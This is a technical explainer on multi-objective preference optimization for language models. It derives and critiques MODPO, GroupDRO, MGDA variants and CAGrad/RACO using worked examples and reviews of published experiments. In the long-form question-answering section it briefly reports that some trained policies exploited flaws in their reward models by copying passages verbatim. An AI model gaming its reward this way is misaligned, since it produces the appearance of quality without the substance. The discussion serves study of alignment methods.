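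**The loss.** The policy under training takes the place of $\pi^*$, and a trained reward model $r_\phi$ takes the place of $r_2$. Write $s = \hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)$ for the policy's margin and $m = r_\phi(y_w) - r_\phi(y_l)$ for the reward margin. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_1}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{s - w_2\, m}{w_1}\right)\right].$$

With more than two objectives, $w_2 m$ becomes a sum of weighted reward margins. When $w_1 = 1$, the loss is ordinary DPO. Changing DPO to this loss takes two extra lines of code.

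The policy's margin $s$ represents a gap in the weighted sum of rewards. Subtracting $w_2 m$ removes the part due to harmlessness, and dividing by $w_1$ converts the rest into units of helpfulness. The result is the logit (the expression inside the logistic function). It equals the helpfulness gap that the policy implies, and training fits it to the helpfulness labels.

Zhou and colleagues proved that this form can still represent every reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Minimising the expected loss gives the optimal policy for the weighted rewards if the reward model is exact, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy is unrestricted.

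### Two worked pairs

Take the pair from the first DPO example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a log-ratio difference of 10. The policy's margin is 1.0 and its DPO loss is 0.313. Now give helpfulness a weight of 0.2, and suppose the reward model scores the more helpful response 1.5 higher on harmlessness. The logit is

$$\frac{1.0 - 0.8 \times 1.5}{0.2} = -1.0,$$

and the loss is 1.313. The policy prefers the right response but still has a high loss, because its preference is too weak. Harmlessness alone justifies a margin of 1.2. A margin of only 1.0 implies that the response is the less helpful of the two, which contradicts the label. The loss comes down to 0.313 once the margin reaches 1.4.

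The table shows how the loss changes with the reward margin when the policy's margin stays at 1.0.

| Reward margin on harmlessness | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | −1.0 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.007 |
| −1.5 | 11.0 | 0.00002 |

In the last row the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. The loss would still be only 0.313 if the policy preferred the safer response by a margin of 1.0.

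The second pair is the one on which weighted rewards and weighted losses disagreed. Response $y_0$ has a helpfulness gap of +4 and a harmlessness gap of −1.5, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Its helpfulness gap means that 98.2% of helpfulness labels favour it, so the expected loss is lowest when the logit is 4:

$$\frac{s + 0.7 \times 1.5}{0.3} = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.15.$$

This is the margin that weighted rewards give, whereas weighted losses gave −0.31.

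### What happens with one label per pair

The result of +0.15 depends on the 1.8% of labels that favour the other response. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and the loss then always falls as the policy's margin grows, so every MODPO step on a pair pushes towards the more helpful response, however harmful it is. The reward margin only changes the strength of the push, which is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{logit})/w_1$.

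With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, this factor starts at 5.0 for a reward margin of +1.5 and at 0.012 for a margin of −1.5. The first pair, whose more helpful response is also safer, gets about 400 times as much weight as the second. MODPO works somewhat like a soft filter against conflicting pairs, so the policy has to learn harmlessness mostly from pairs on which the objectives agree. If nearly all pairs conflict, it has little to learn from. This may be one reason Li and colleagues found that MODPO's trade-offs got worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose.

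### The experiments

#### Safety

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on 10,000 BeaverTails examples. They first trained a DPO model on the harmlessness labels and used its implicit reward to compute the reward margin. They also used this model as the policy for a helpfulness weight of zero, where the MODPO loss is undefined.

In the synthetic version of the experiment, two public reward models replaced the human labels and later scored the trained policies. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is because refusing to answer is easy to learn through reinforcement learning. With $\beta = 0.1$, MODPO moved no further from the reference model than RLHF did. With $\beta = 0.5$, its lead was larger, but it also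 moved somewhat further, which may account for part of the lead.

MODPO also beat the weighted sum of losses and DPO soups at both values of $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute its lead over the weighted sum to learning one objective at a time instead of from two noisy sets of labels at once. The scoring also suited MODPO, since it used the same rewards whose weighted sum MODPO aims to maximise.

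With human labels, MODPO was compared only with reinforcement learning, and it again had the better Pareto front. Its advantage over the other DPO methods was therefore shown only in the synthetic test. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but the older GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because rating answers to harmful prompts violated GPT-4's content policy.

Sample answers show how the weights affect the policy's responses. When a user asked for the US Secretary of State's home address, the policy trained only for helpfulness gave what it presented as a private address. With a helpfulness weight of 0.4 the policy gave an office address, and with 0.1 it refused. But the middle setting does not always produce a sensible compromise. When asked how to sell drugs, the policy with a weight of 0.4 first refused and then gave advice.

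#### Long-form question answering

In the second task, LLaMA-7B answered questions using passages from Wikipedia. The primary objective was overall human preference, and the reward margin came from a public reward model for relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO outperformed reinforcement learning in all three pairings at a similar distance from the reference model. Its advantage was clearest for relevance and factuality, whose reward models give each part of a sentence either +1 or −1. Zhou and colleagues think such coarse scores add noise to reinforcement learning. MODPO also did better in two tests with three objectives.

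The same reward models supplied the training signal and the final scores, so some of the gains may come from exploiting flaws in those models. For example, when overall preference had a low weight, some policies copied passages word for word, which avoids both factual errors and omissions.

#### Computing time

MODPO's saving in training time grows with the number of policies in the front. In the safety experiment, each policy takes 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning, so the six weights take about 24 and 83 GPU hours in total. For the four weights in the question-answering experiment, the totals are about 38 and 136.

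### Errors in the reward margin

The labels fix the scale of the primary reward, because a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The other rewards have no fixed scale. Suppose both weights are 0.5 but the harmlessness scores are ten times too large. The policy then maximises $0.5\,r_1 + 5\,r_2$, which is 5.5 times a mixture with weights of 0.09 and 0.91. Harmlessness dominates the trade-off, and the policy also moves further from the reference model, as if $\beta$ were 5.5 times smaller.

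A developer with held-out harmlessness labels can correct this by rescaling the scores until they predict the labels at the right rate, but this doesn't work for rewards without labels. The code released by Zhou and colleagues includes an example that balances summary quality against length, with a simple length penalty as the reward. No data can determine how many words are worth one unit of quality, so the developer has to decide. The developer also chooses the sign of the length reward, which Tsoi and Dönmez reversed to steer a model towards longer or shorter answers.

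Random errors in the reward model's scores can also change the optimal policy considerably. In the example with gaps of +4 and −1.5, the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.1$ picked the more helpful response 82% of the time. If the reward model estimates the harmlessness gap as −1.0 instead, this rises to 99.3%, and if it estimates −2.0, it falls to 12%. Such errors are likely if the reward model was trained on the pairs it scores, because models tend to be overconfident about their own training data. Training the reward model on one half of the data and the policy on the other would reduce this risk.

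A MODPO reward model scores only responses already in the dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy generates new responses and can drift towards ones that the reward model overrates.

### When the primary weight is close to zero

Dividing by $w_1$ can make the gradient very large, because the factor $\sigma(-\text{logit})/w_1$ can approach 5 when the weight is 0.2 and 100 when it is 0.01. Ren and colleagues saw unstable training and weaker results when they ran MODPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with weights close to zero. They suspected that MODPO also worked poorly with prompt tuning, which they used to train extra input vectors, and they left its language-model results out of their main comparison. Their experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that small weights cause instability, but the formula also gives reason to expect it.

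Limiting the size of each step helps only partly, because the loss also becomes very sharp. With a weight of 0.01, a change of 0.1 in the policy's margin moves the logit from −5 to +5. Some pairs then get nearly the full gradient and others almost none. The lowest non-zero weight Zhou and colleagues report is 0.1, so their results do not cover weights this small.

One way to avoid the problem is to make the objective with the larger weight the primary one, so that with two objectives the divisor is never below 0.5. This requires a reward model for each objective, but a developer who trains the whole range of trade-offs already has both, since the models at the two ends are ordinary DPO models with implicit rewards. Zhou and colleagues compared fronts built with different primary objectives and types of reward model and found similar performance, but they did not switch the primary objective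 partway along a front.

Another variant, designed for objectives without preference pairs, assigns labels by coin flip and puts every objective into the reward margin. Because either response is equally likely to be labelled as preferred, the expected loss is lowest when the logit is zero, which makes the policy's margin equal to the weighted sum of the reward gaps. This variant has no small divisor, but it needs a reward model for every objective, and the random labels add noise but no information.

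### When the reward model is worth its cost

MODPO needs a new training run for every set of weights. With weights in steps of 0.2, there are 6 sets for two objectives, 21 for three and 126 for five. At 4.0 GPU hours each, the 126 runs would take about 500 GPU hours. Weighted losses need as many runs, but no reward models. When Ren and colleagues trained small web-search ranking models on five objectives, MODPO took 27,060 seconds to produce 11 trade-offs, compared with 14,649 for weighted losses, and its Pareto front was worse.

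The extra work is easiest to justify when the reward already exists as a public model, a rule or a length count. The developer then needs preference pairs for only one objective. The extra work is also modest when the developer wants many trade-offs, because they can use one reward model for every set of weights and store its scores for reuse. In the safety experiment, one of the six policies also served as the reward model.

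MODPO needs two training runs for a single trade-off between two sets of binary labels, while a weighted sum of losses needs only one. The second run makes sense if it matters how much responses differ, for example because some are slightly harmful and others extremely so, and if the reward model's scores reflect those differences. If the scores are unreliable, weighted losses are safer because they limit how much any one objective can contribute.

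### Objections from later work

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not add up linearly. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, a gain of 7 points in helpfulness always makes up for a loss of 3 points in harmlessness, even if the response is already dangerous. MODPO cannot express a limit beyond which helpfulness stops counting.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues against merging the objectives into one reward, and its method does not assume that preferences come from scores for individual responses. That assumption fails when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those choices. MODPO relies on such scores for every objective. DPO's Bradley-Terry model makes the same assumption, so removing the reward model would not be enough to avoid it.

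Other critics focus on the reward model itself. Liu and colleagues present AMoPO as lighter partly because it needs no reward model. Chen and colleagues argue that explicit reward models add complexity and distort the trade-off the user asked for, as happens when the scores have the wrong scale. They also say MODPO needs separate reward models for different weights, but Zhou and colleagues reuse the same one for all of them.

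Chen and colleagues also object that MODPO remains sensitive to gradient conflicts. MODPO has only one loss, so there are no separate objective gradients to reconcile, but different preference pairs can still pull the policy in opposite directions. Their experiments compare their method with AMoPO and weighted losses, but not with MODPO. Liu and colleagues do compare AMoPO with MODPO, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the reward model, because AMoPO also normalises for length.

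## Letting losses and gradients set the weights

A developer who uses fixed weights must choose in advance how much each objective counts. A developer who has no particular weights in mind, and only wants to avoid neglecting any objective, can let an algorithm recompute the weights at every training step from the current losses or gradients.

### GroupDRO: more weight for higher losses

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, tries to minimise whichever loss is highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the training algorithm for classifiers that fail on rare kinds of example. With objectives in place of groups of examples, each step multiplies every weight $c_k$ by the exponential of its loss and rescales the weights to sum to one:

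$$c_k \leftarrow \frac{c_k\, e^{\gamma \mathcal{L}_k}}{\sum_j c_j\, e^{\gamma \mathcal{L}_j}}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weights change in response to the losses. If $\gamma = 0.1$, the weights start equal, and the two losses stay at 0.6 and 0.3, the weight on the higher loss is 0.507 after one step and 0.95 after 100. Because the weights accumulate past losses, a small but persistent gap between the losses has a large effect, and the weights stay unequal after the gap closes. The update uses only the losses, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective.

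*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* applies this idea to preference losses. It trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from five countries, and raised accuracy for the country where it was lowest. But the prompts identified the country, so the policy could answer differently for each one, whereas a policy trained on helpfulness and harmlessness has to satisfy both with the same answer. According to the paper, concentrating on the worst loss can lower average performance, and the method helps little when the groups are balanced and equally hard.

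GroupDRO also needs the losses to stay above zero, because a network that fits all its training data perfectly has no loss left to prioritise. On a text classification task, Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained with standard settings got 66.4% of the worst group's test examples right with GroupDRO and 65.7% with an ordinary average loss. With early stopping, the figures were 77.7% and 66.0%. DPO usually makes a single pass over the data, so it is closer to the early-stopping case.

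*MINT* (2026) applies the same principle when building the dataset. It chooses the preferred and rejected responses by their lowest score on any objective, then trains with the ordinary DPO loss. A response scoring 0.6 and 0.5 on two objectives would beat one scoring 0.9 and 0.2. This removes the weights, but the scores have to be on comparable scales.

### MGDA: the shortest combined gradient

GroupDRO takes no account of whether the gradients conflict. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted to deep networks, computes the weights from the gradients themselves. The weighted averages of the gradients $g_k$ form a set called their convex hull. MGDA finds the shortest vector $v$ in this set:

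$$v = \sum_k c_k g_k, \qquad c = \arg\min_{c_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k c_k = 1}\Big\|\sum_k c_k g_k\Big\|^2.$$

To first order, a step of $-\eta v$ lowers every loss by at least $\eta\|v\|^2$. This is because $v$ is the shortest vector in the hull, and moving from it a little way towards any gradient $g_k$ stays inside the hull, so the move cannot produce a shorter vector. Therefore $v\cdot(g_k - v) \ge 0$, or equivalently $v\cdot g_k \ge \|v\|^2$. If $v$ is zero, the point is Pareto critical and no direction lowers every loss.

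For two objectives there is a closed form:

$$c_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1,$$

with $c_1$ set to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. For more objectives, Sener and Koltun use an iterative solver, which needs only the dot products between gradients.

For the earlier helpfulness and harmlessness gradients, $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, the formula gives $c_1 = 1.8/3.6 = 0.5$ and $v = (0.1, 0.3)$. Both losses fall by $0.1\eta$, whereas fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raised the harmlessness loss.

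The two losses fall by the same amount because $v$ is perpendicular to $g_1 - g_2$ whenever both weights are positive, so the shorter gradient limits progress on both objectives. If $g_2$ shrinks to a tenth of its length, the helpfulness weight drops to 0.08 and both losses fall by only $0.003\eta$, although the helpfulness gradient has not changed. If $g_2$ is zero, $v$ is also zero, and training stalls even if the helpfulness loss is still high.

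The guarantee of common descent also assumes exact gradients and a plain gradient step, and language model training usually has neither. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) reports that $v$ is biased when the gradients come from small batches. Suppose a model has one parameter and both true slopes are 0.5, but each slope is independently estimated as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then $v$, the shortest combination, is the smaller of the two estimates, which averages 0.25 instead of 0.5.

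Adam, the usual optimiser, causes a separate problem because it rescales each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients. Its first step therefore moves every parameter by about the same amount. With $v = (0.1, 0.3)$, that step is roughly $-\eta(1, 1)$, which lowers the helpfulness loss by $\eta$ but raises the harmlessness loss by $0.2\eta$.

### Rescaling the gradients

One remedy for stalling is to divide every gradient by its length before looking for the shortest vector. With two objectives, the resulting direction always bisects the angle between the gradients. In the example with the shrunken $g_2$, the helpfulness loss again falls by $0.1\eta$ per step and the harmlessness loss by $0.01\eta$. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, 2025) use this rescaling in GAPO, the reinforcement-learning counterpart, and prove that the direction still improves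 every objective. The drawback is that an objective whose loss is almost at its minimum influences the direction as much as one whose loss has barely fallen. The first objective's short gradient may be mostly batch noise, which the rescaling enlarges.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues propose MGDA-Decoupled, which divides each gradient by its loss instead:

$$c = \arg\min_{c_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k c_k = 1}\Big\|\sum_k c_k\, \frac{g_k}{\mathcal{L}_k}\Big\|, \qquad \text{step} = -\eta\sum_k c_k\, g_k.$$

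The name refers to the mismatch between the two formulas: the weights come from the rescaled gradients but multiply the raw ones.

Suppose the helpfulness loss is 0.6 and the harmlessness loss is 0.3. The rescaled gradients are then $(1.67, 0)$ and $(-2.67, 2)$, which give weights of 0.68 and 0.32. Applying these weights to the raw gradients gives the vector $(0.43, 0.19)$. The helpfulness loss falls by $0.43\eta$, but the harmlessness loss rises by $0.23\eta$.

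MGDA-Decoupled therefore does not guarantee common descent, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues present it as ensuring simultaneous improvement. Their illustration of common descent assumes equal losses, for which the method gives the same weights as plain MGDA. With the gradients in this example, the step lowers both losses only if neither loss is more than about 22% higher than the other.

The decoupling causes this, not the division by the loss. If the same weights multiplied the rescaled gradients, the losses would fall by $0.29\eta$ and $0.15\eta$, which is the same percentage of each loss. LibMTL, an open-source library for training on several tasks, already offered a version of loss-rescaled MGDA that applies the weights to the rescaled gradients.

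### A toy problem

To compare the algorithms, Vári-Kakas and colleagues built a problem with two parameters and two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = 20\big[e^{(\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2} - 1\big].$$

The first loss is a smooth bowl around (0, 1). The second is zero everywhere on the unit circle and rises steeply on both sides. Both are zero at (0, 1), so that point minimises both. At the starting point the losses are almost equal, at 2.08 and 2.16, but the gradient of the second is about eight times as long as that of the first.

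| Algorithm | Steps to come within 0.01 of the solution |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA with unit-length gradients | 319 |
| GroupDRO | 823 |
| Equal fixed weights | 1,201 |
| Plain MGDA | did not converge |

GroupDRO and equal weights follow the steep loss to the circle and then move slowly along it. Plain MGDA also reaches the circle but stalls there, because the second gradient almost vanishes and receives nearly all the weight. MGDA-Decoupled avoids the stall because the second loss approaches zero faster than its gradient does. The ratio of that gradient to its loss therefore grows near the circle, and the weight moves to the first loss.

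This advantage depends on the second loss reaching zero. Adding 0.5 to that loss would change neither the gradients nor the solution, but the ratio would then shrink towards zero near the circle. The nearly solved objective would therefore get almost all the weight, as it does in plain MGDA.

### Whether a higher loss means further from convergence

Real DPO losses have something like this added constant. Vári-Kakas and colleagues justify their method partly by the Polyak step size, a rule that estimates the distance to the optimum as the loss divided by the length of its gradient. They note that the estimate assumes the lowest attainable loss is about zero, which is not true when labels are noisy.

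In the earlier example, the lowest attainable loss was 0.20 with fairly clean labels and 0.56 with noisy ones. If both losses are at 0.60 and are quadratic with the same curvature, the noisy objective's gradient is about a third as long as the clean one's. The Polyak estimate then places the noisy objective three times as far from its optimum as the clean one, when it is about a third as far. If the gradients are at right angles, MGDA-Decoupled gives 91% of the weight to the noisy objective, even though its loss is already close to its minimum.

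Label noise can differ considerably between objectives in one dataset. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports final annotator agreement of 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A method that gives more weight to higher losses would probably favour coherence and complexity, whether or not the policy had more to learn about them.

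*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou et al., 2024) tested the effect of label noise on image classifiers by randomising some of one task's training labels. When 80% of one digit's labels were randomised in a dataset with two digits per image, GroupDRO quickly moved most of the weight to that digit. MGDA favoured it at first but later returned to nearly equal weights. Both methods became less accurate on the clean digit. Equal fixed weights performed well in this test but did worse than most adaptive methods on a harder image dataset.

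Their alternative weights each task by its *excess risk*, the current loss minus the lowest attainable one, which they estimate from the history of the gradients. It was the only adaptive method that gave the noisy task a small weight. They did not test language models, but a DPO developer could approximate this by training one policy per objective, recording its loss on held-out pairs, and subtracting that value from the objective's current loss during joint training. This requires an extra training run for each objective.

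### Results on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for one pass on UltraFeedback's four objectives. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the dataset's highest-scoring response to the same prompt. The tables show net win rates, which are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. "Summed scores" means ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by their total score across the four objectives.

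| Gemma-2-2b | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Unit-length MGDA | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| GroupDRO | 5.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Equal weights | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 14.8 |
| Summed scores | 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
| Before training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |

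| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Instruction following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | −52.0 | −43.7 | −57.1 | −51.4 | −59.4 |
| Unit-length MGDA | −52.7 | −42.6 | −56.8 | −51.0 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | −52.5 | −44.2 | −57.7 | −52.1 | −60.9 |
| Equal weights | −53.4 | −44.5 | −57.4 | −51.7 | −60.1 |
| Summed scores | −53.6 | −44.2 | −58.8 | −51.7 | −62.3 |
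| Before training | −57.4 | −45.2 | −61.4 | −54.9 | −64.1 |

MGDA-Decoupled had the best overall score on both models. It beat equal weights by 0.3 to 1.4 points on every objective, and by 1.2 points overall on one model and 0.7 on the other. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested for statistical significance only against the untrained starting models. Every method had a significant overall gain on Qwen, but only MGDA-Decoupled had one on Gemma.

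They take the consistent lead over equal weights as a sign that MGDA-Decoupled gets closer to the Pareto front. The other results give less support for using gradient geometry in general. Unit-length MGDA did worse than equal weights on all four objectives with Gemma but better on all four with Qwen.

The language-model experiments also do not show that dividing by the loss helped, because they did not include plain MGDA. All DPO losses start at 0.693, so MGDA-Decoupled starts with the same weights as plain MGDA and departs from them only as the losses become unequal. The paper reports win rates but not the losses or weights during training, which would show how far the two methods diverged.

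UltraFeedback is also a mild test because its four objectives use the same responses and often agree. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger benefits where objectives conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness can. MGDA-Decoupled is also more likely to raise one of the losses in those cases.

### Fairness and the trade-off nobody chose

Vári-Kakas and colleagues present the choice of algorithm as a question of fairness. A model has limited capacity, and fixed weights can give too much of it to objectives that are easy to learn, well represented in the data or already favoured by the starting model. They call this procedural unfairness.

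Their argument is most convincing when several objectives nearly duplicate one another. Suppose four objectives all have the gradient $(1, 0)$ and harmlessness has $(-0.8, 0.6)$. With equal weights of 0.2, each step raises the harmlessness loss by $0.44\eta$. The duplicates do not change the convex hull of the gradients, so plain MGDA takes the same step as it would with harmlessness and only one of the four, and lowers every loss by $0.1\eta$. Under MGDA, splitting helpfulness into four sub-scores therefore does not make it outweigh harmlessness.

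The same property protects trivial objectives as strongly as important ones, which is not the same as being fair to the people who care about them. If brevity is one of the objectives, plain MGDA rules out any step that raises the brevity loss, even one that would make the model much safer. It also cannot make an overly cautious starting model more useful if that means raising the harmlessness loss.

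An automatic method still chooses a trade-off, but the developer does not see that choice being made. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that MGDA can converge to any point on the Pareto set, with no explicit control over which. In the earlier example with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$, the result depends on the starting point. MGDA stops at $\theta = 1$ when it starts from $\theta = 2$, giving losses of 0 and 4, and at $\theta = -1$ when it starts from $\theta = -2$, giving losses of 4 and 0. Equal fixed weights lead to $\theta = 0$ from either start, with both losses at 1.

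MGDA-Decoupled also reaches $\theta = 0$ in this example, because it can raise one loss to lower the other. When two objectives conflict and neither gradient is zero, it can stop only where the losses are equal. At a stopping point, the raw gradients cancel with weights $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the rescaled ones with $c_1/\mathcal{L}_1$ and $c_2/\mathcal{L}_2$, which is possible only if $\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathcal{L}_2$. GroupDRO also pushes conflicting objectives towards equal losses.

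The trade-off produced by equalising losses depends on the quality of the labels. If the lowest attainable losses are 0.20 for an objective with clean labels and 0.56 for one with noisier labels, equalising them leaves the first at least 0.36 above its minimum. Few developers would choose that trade-off deliberately. They can at least see which trade-off the algorithm is making by logging each objective's weight and loss throughout training. If they object to it, they have found a preference that they could express with fixed weights.

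## Correcting conflicting gradients around chosen weights

With fixed weights, the developer chooses the trade-off, but a training step can raise one loss even when another direction would lower them all. MGDA avoids such steps but doesn't let the developer control the trade-off. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) compromises by starting from the weighted gradient and changing it by a limited amount to help whichever objective would otherwise do worst.

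### How CAGrad chooses a step

Let $g_0 = \sum_k w_k g_k$ be the weighted gradient. If the parameters move by $-\eta d$, the loss for objective $k$ falls by about $\eta\, g_k\cdot d$. CAGrad looks for the update vector $d$ that makes the smallest of these decreases as large as possible:

$$\max_{d}\ \min_k\ g_k\cdot d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The radius $c$ limits the correction. At $c=0$ the update is the plain weighted gradient, and as $c$ grows its direction approaches MGDA's. A loss can still rise when $c$ is below 1, but when $c$ is at least 1 no loss rises to first order, because the search region then includes a zero update.

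Searching over $d$ directly would mean searching over every parameter of the model, so CAGrad solves an equivalent problem with one unknown per objective. Let $G_p=\sum_k p_k g_k$ be a mixture of the gradients, where the correction weights $p_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. The algorithm chooses $p$ to minimise

$$G_p\cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|,$$

and then moves the full radius from $g_0$ in the direction of $G_p$:

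$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|}.$$

If two gradients point the same way, the correction multiplies the step length by $1+c$. If they point in opposite directions, as on a single conflicting pair, it can only shorten the step, multiplying its length by $1-c$ (for $c$ below 1). The correction gives a useful new direction only in the cases between these two.

### Evidence from other kinds of model

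*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* introduced CAGrad with equal weights. In a two-parameter problem with a steep valley, gradient descent on the average loss got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad reached the Pareto set from all five. In the runs that got stuck, one gradient dominated the other, so the parameters jumped between the valley walls instead of moving along the floor.

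On two image datasets, the paper compared networks trained on several tasks with separate networks trained on one task each. On the first dataset, training on several tasks reduced average performance by 0.2% with CAGrad, 1.4% with MGDA and 5.6% with equal fixed weights. On the second, the drops were 11.6%, 44.1% and 22.6%, respectively. The paper tried nine values for CAGrad's radius and used the one with the best training loss.

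Later work questioned whether such methods are needed. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) found that adding the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, matched or beat complex optimisers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reported that a weighted sum with well-chosen weights could match the specialised methods on language and vision tasks, although its grid search for the weights took a prohibitive amount of computation. A fair test of the specialised methods on language models would therefore compare them with a sweep of weighted sums, each properly tuned.

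### RACO line by line

Chen and colleagues adapted CAGrad to DPO losses and called the method RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives). They replaced CAGrad's equal weights with weights chosen by the developer and added a clipping step. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of preference pairs.
2. Compute each objective's DPO loss on the batch and its gradient $g_k$.
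3. Form the weighted gradient $g_0$ from the developer's weights $w_k$.
4. Find the correction weights $p_k$ by solving CAGrad's minimisation problem. With two objectives, this means solving a quadratic equation and checking the two endpoints.
5. Clip each correction weight to the developer's weight: $\tilde p_k = \min(p_k, w_k)$.
6. Form the clipped mixture $\tilde G = \sum_k \tilde p_k g_k$.
7. Set the update to $g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\tilde G/\|\tilde G\|$, or to $g_0$ if the clipped mixture is zero.
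8. Move the parameters by $-\eta$ times the update.

Step 5 is the only difference from CAGrad with weights. Chen and colleagues added it because CAGrad gives most of its correction to whichever objective is losing out, often the one the developer cares about least. They call the clipped version CAGrad-Clip, and Vu and colleagues used it as the trainer in OGC-DPO. ai-sherpa notes in *RACO reproduction bundle* that there is no official code and provides an implementation written from the paper.

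### A worked step

The earlier gradients, $g_1=(1,0)$ for helpfulness and $g_2=(-0.8,0.6)$ for harmlessness, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, give a weighted gradient of $(0.28, 0.24)$, which has length 0.369. If $c=0.8$, the update may differ from this weighted gradient by up to 0.295.

CAGrad's correction weights are 0.36 for helpfulness and 0.64 for harmlessness. Clipping leaves the helpfulness weight unchanged and reduces the harmlessness weight to 0.40. The table gives the first-order decrease in each loss as a multiple of $\eta$.

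| Method | Update vector | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | (0.28, 0.24) | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| CAGrad | (0.17, 0.51) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| CAGrad-Clip | (0.33, 0.53) | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

CAGrad lowers both losses equally, which ignores the developer's preference for helpfulness. The clipped version also lowers both, but lowers the helpfulness loss more.

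The last column makes the corrected methods look better than they are because their steps are longer (0.54 for CAGrad and 0.62 for the clipped version). If all three steps were as long as the plain sum's, the weighted loss would fall by 0.136 with the plain sum, 0.130 with clipping and 0.117 with CAGrad. For a given step length, no step lowers the weighted loss more than one along the weighted gradient.

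Every corrected update is also a weighted sum of the same two gradients. CAGrad's step has the same direction as a plain step with weights of 0.50 and 0.50, and the clipped step has the same direction as a plain step with weights of 0.54 and 0.46. Clipping limits the correction weights, and Chen and colleagues describe it as keeping each objective within its assigned importance. But step 7 then stretches the correction back to its full length, and in this example harmlessness still supplies 53% of the weight in the correction, although the developer gave it 40%.

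With these gradients, the harmlessness loss still rises if the radius $c$ is below 0.22. When $c$ is below about 0.54, CAGrad puts all its correction weight on harmlessness. Clipping then has no effect, because shrinking a single vector does not change its direction.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns convergence. It assumes smooth losses, a small enough fixed step size and $c<1$. Any limit point of training is then a critical point of the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w$, and therefore Pareto critical. The earlier bound on the weighted gradient's smallest squared norm becomes

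$$\frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}.$$

A radius of 0.4 raises the bound by a factor of 1.2, and a radius of 0.8 by a factor of 2.8.

RACO respects the developer's weights in the long run because it can stop only where the plain weighted sum could also stop. Any advantage must therefore come from the path taken during training, either because it leads to a better critical point or because training ends before reaching one. If the weighted loss had a single critical point, both methods would give the same model after enough training.

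The theorem also provides little information about the particular correction that RACO uses, because its proof needs only the limit on the correction's length. A correction of the same length in a random direction would satisfy the theorem too. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) similarly attributes CAGrad's guarantee to the limit on the radius rather than to the worst-case search.

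The second theorem shows that, for two objectives, the clipped correction is at least as well aligned with the weighted gradient as CAGrad's unclipped one, which improves the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at that step. In the worked example, clipping raises the cosine between the correction and the weighted gradient from 0.33 to 0.77. Chen and colleagues call this acceleration, but the comparison is with CAGrad. By the same measure, the best possible correction would point along the weighted gradient, which amounts to taking a longer step with no correction.

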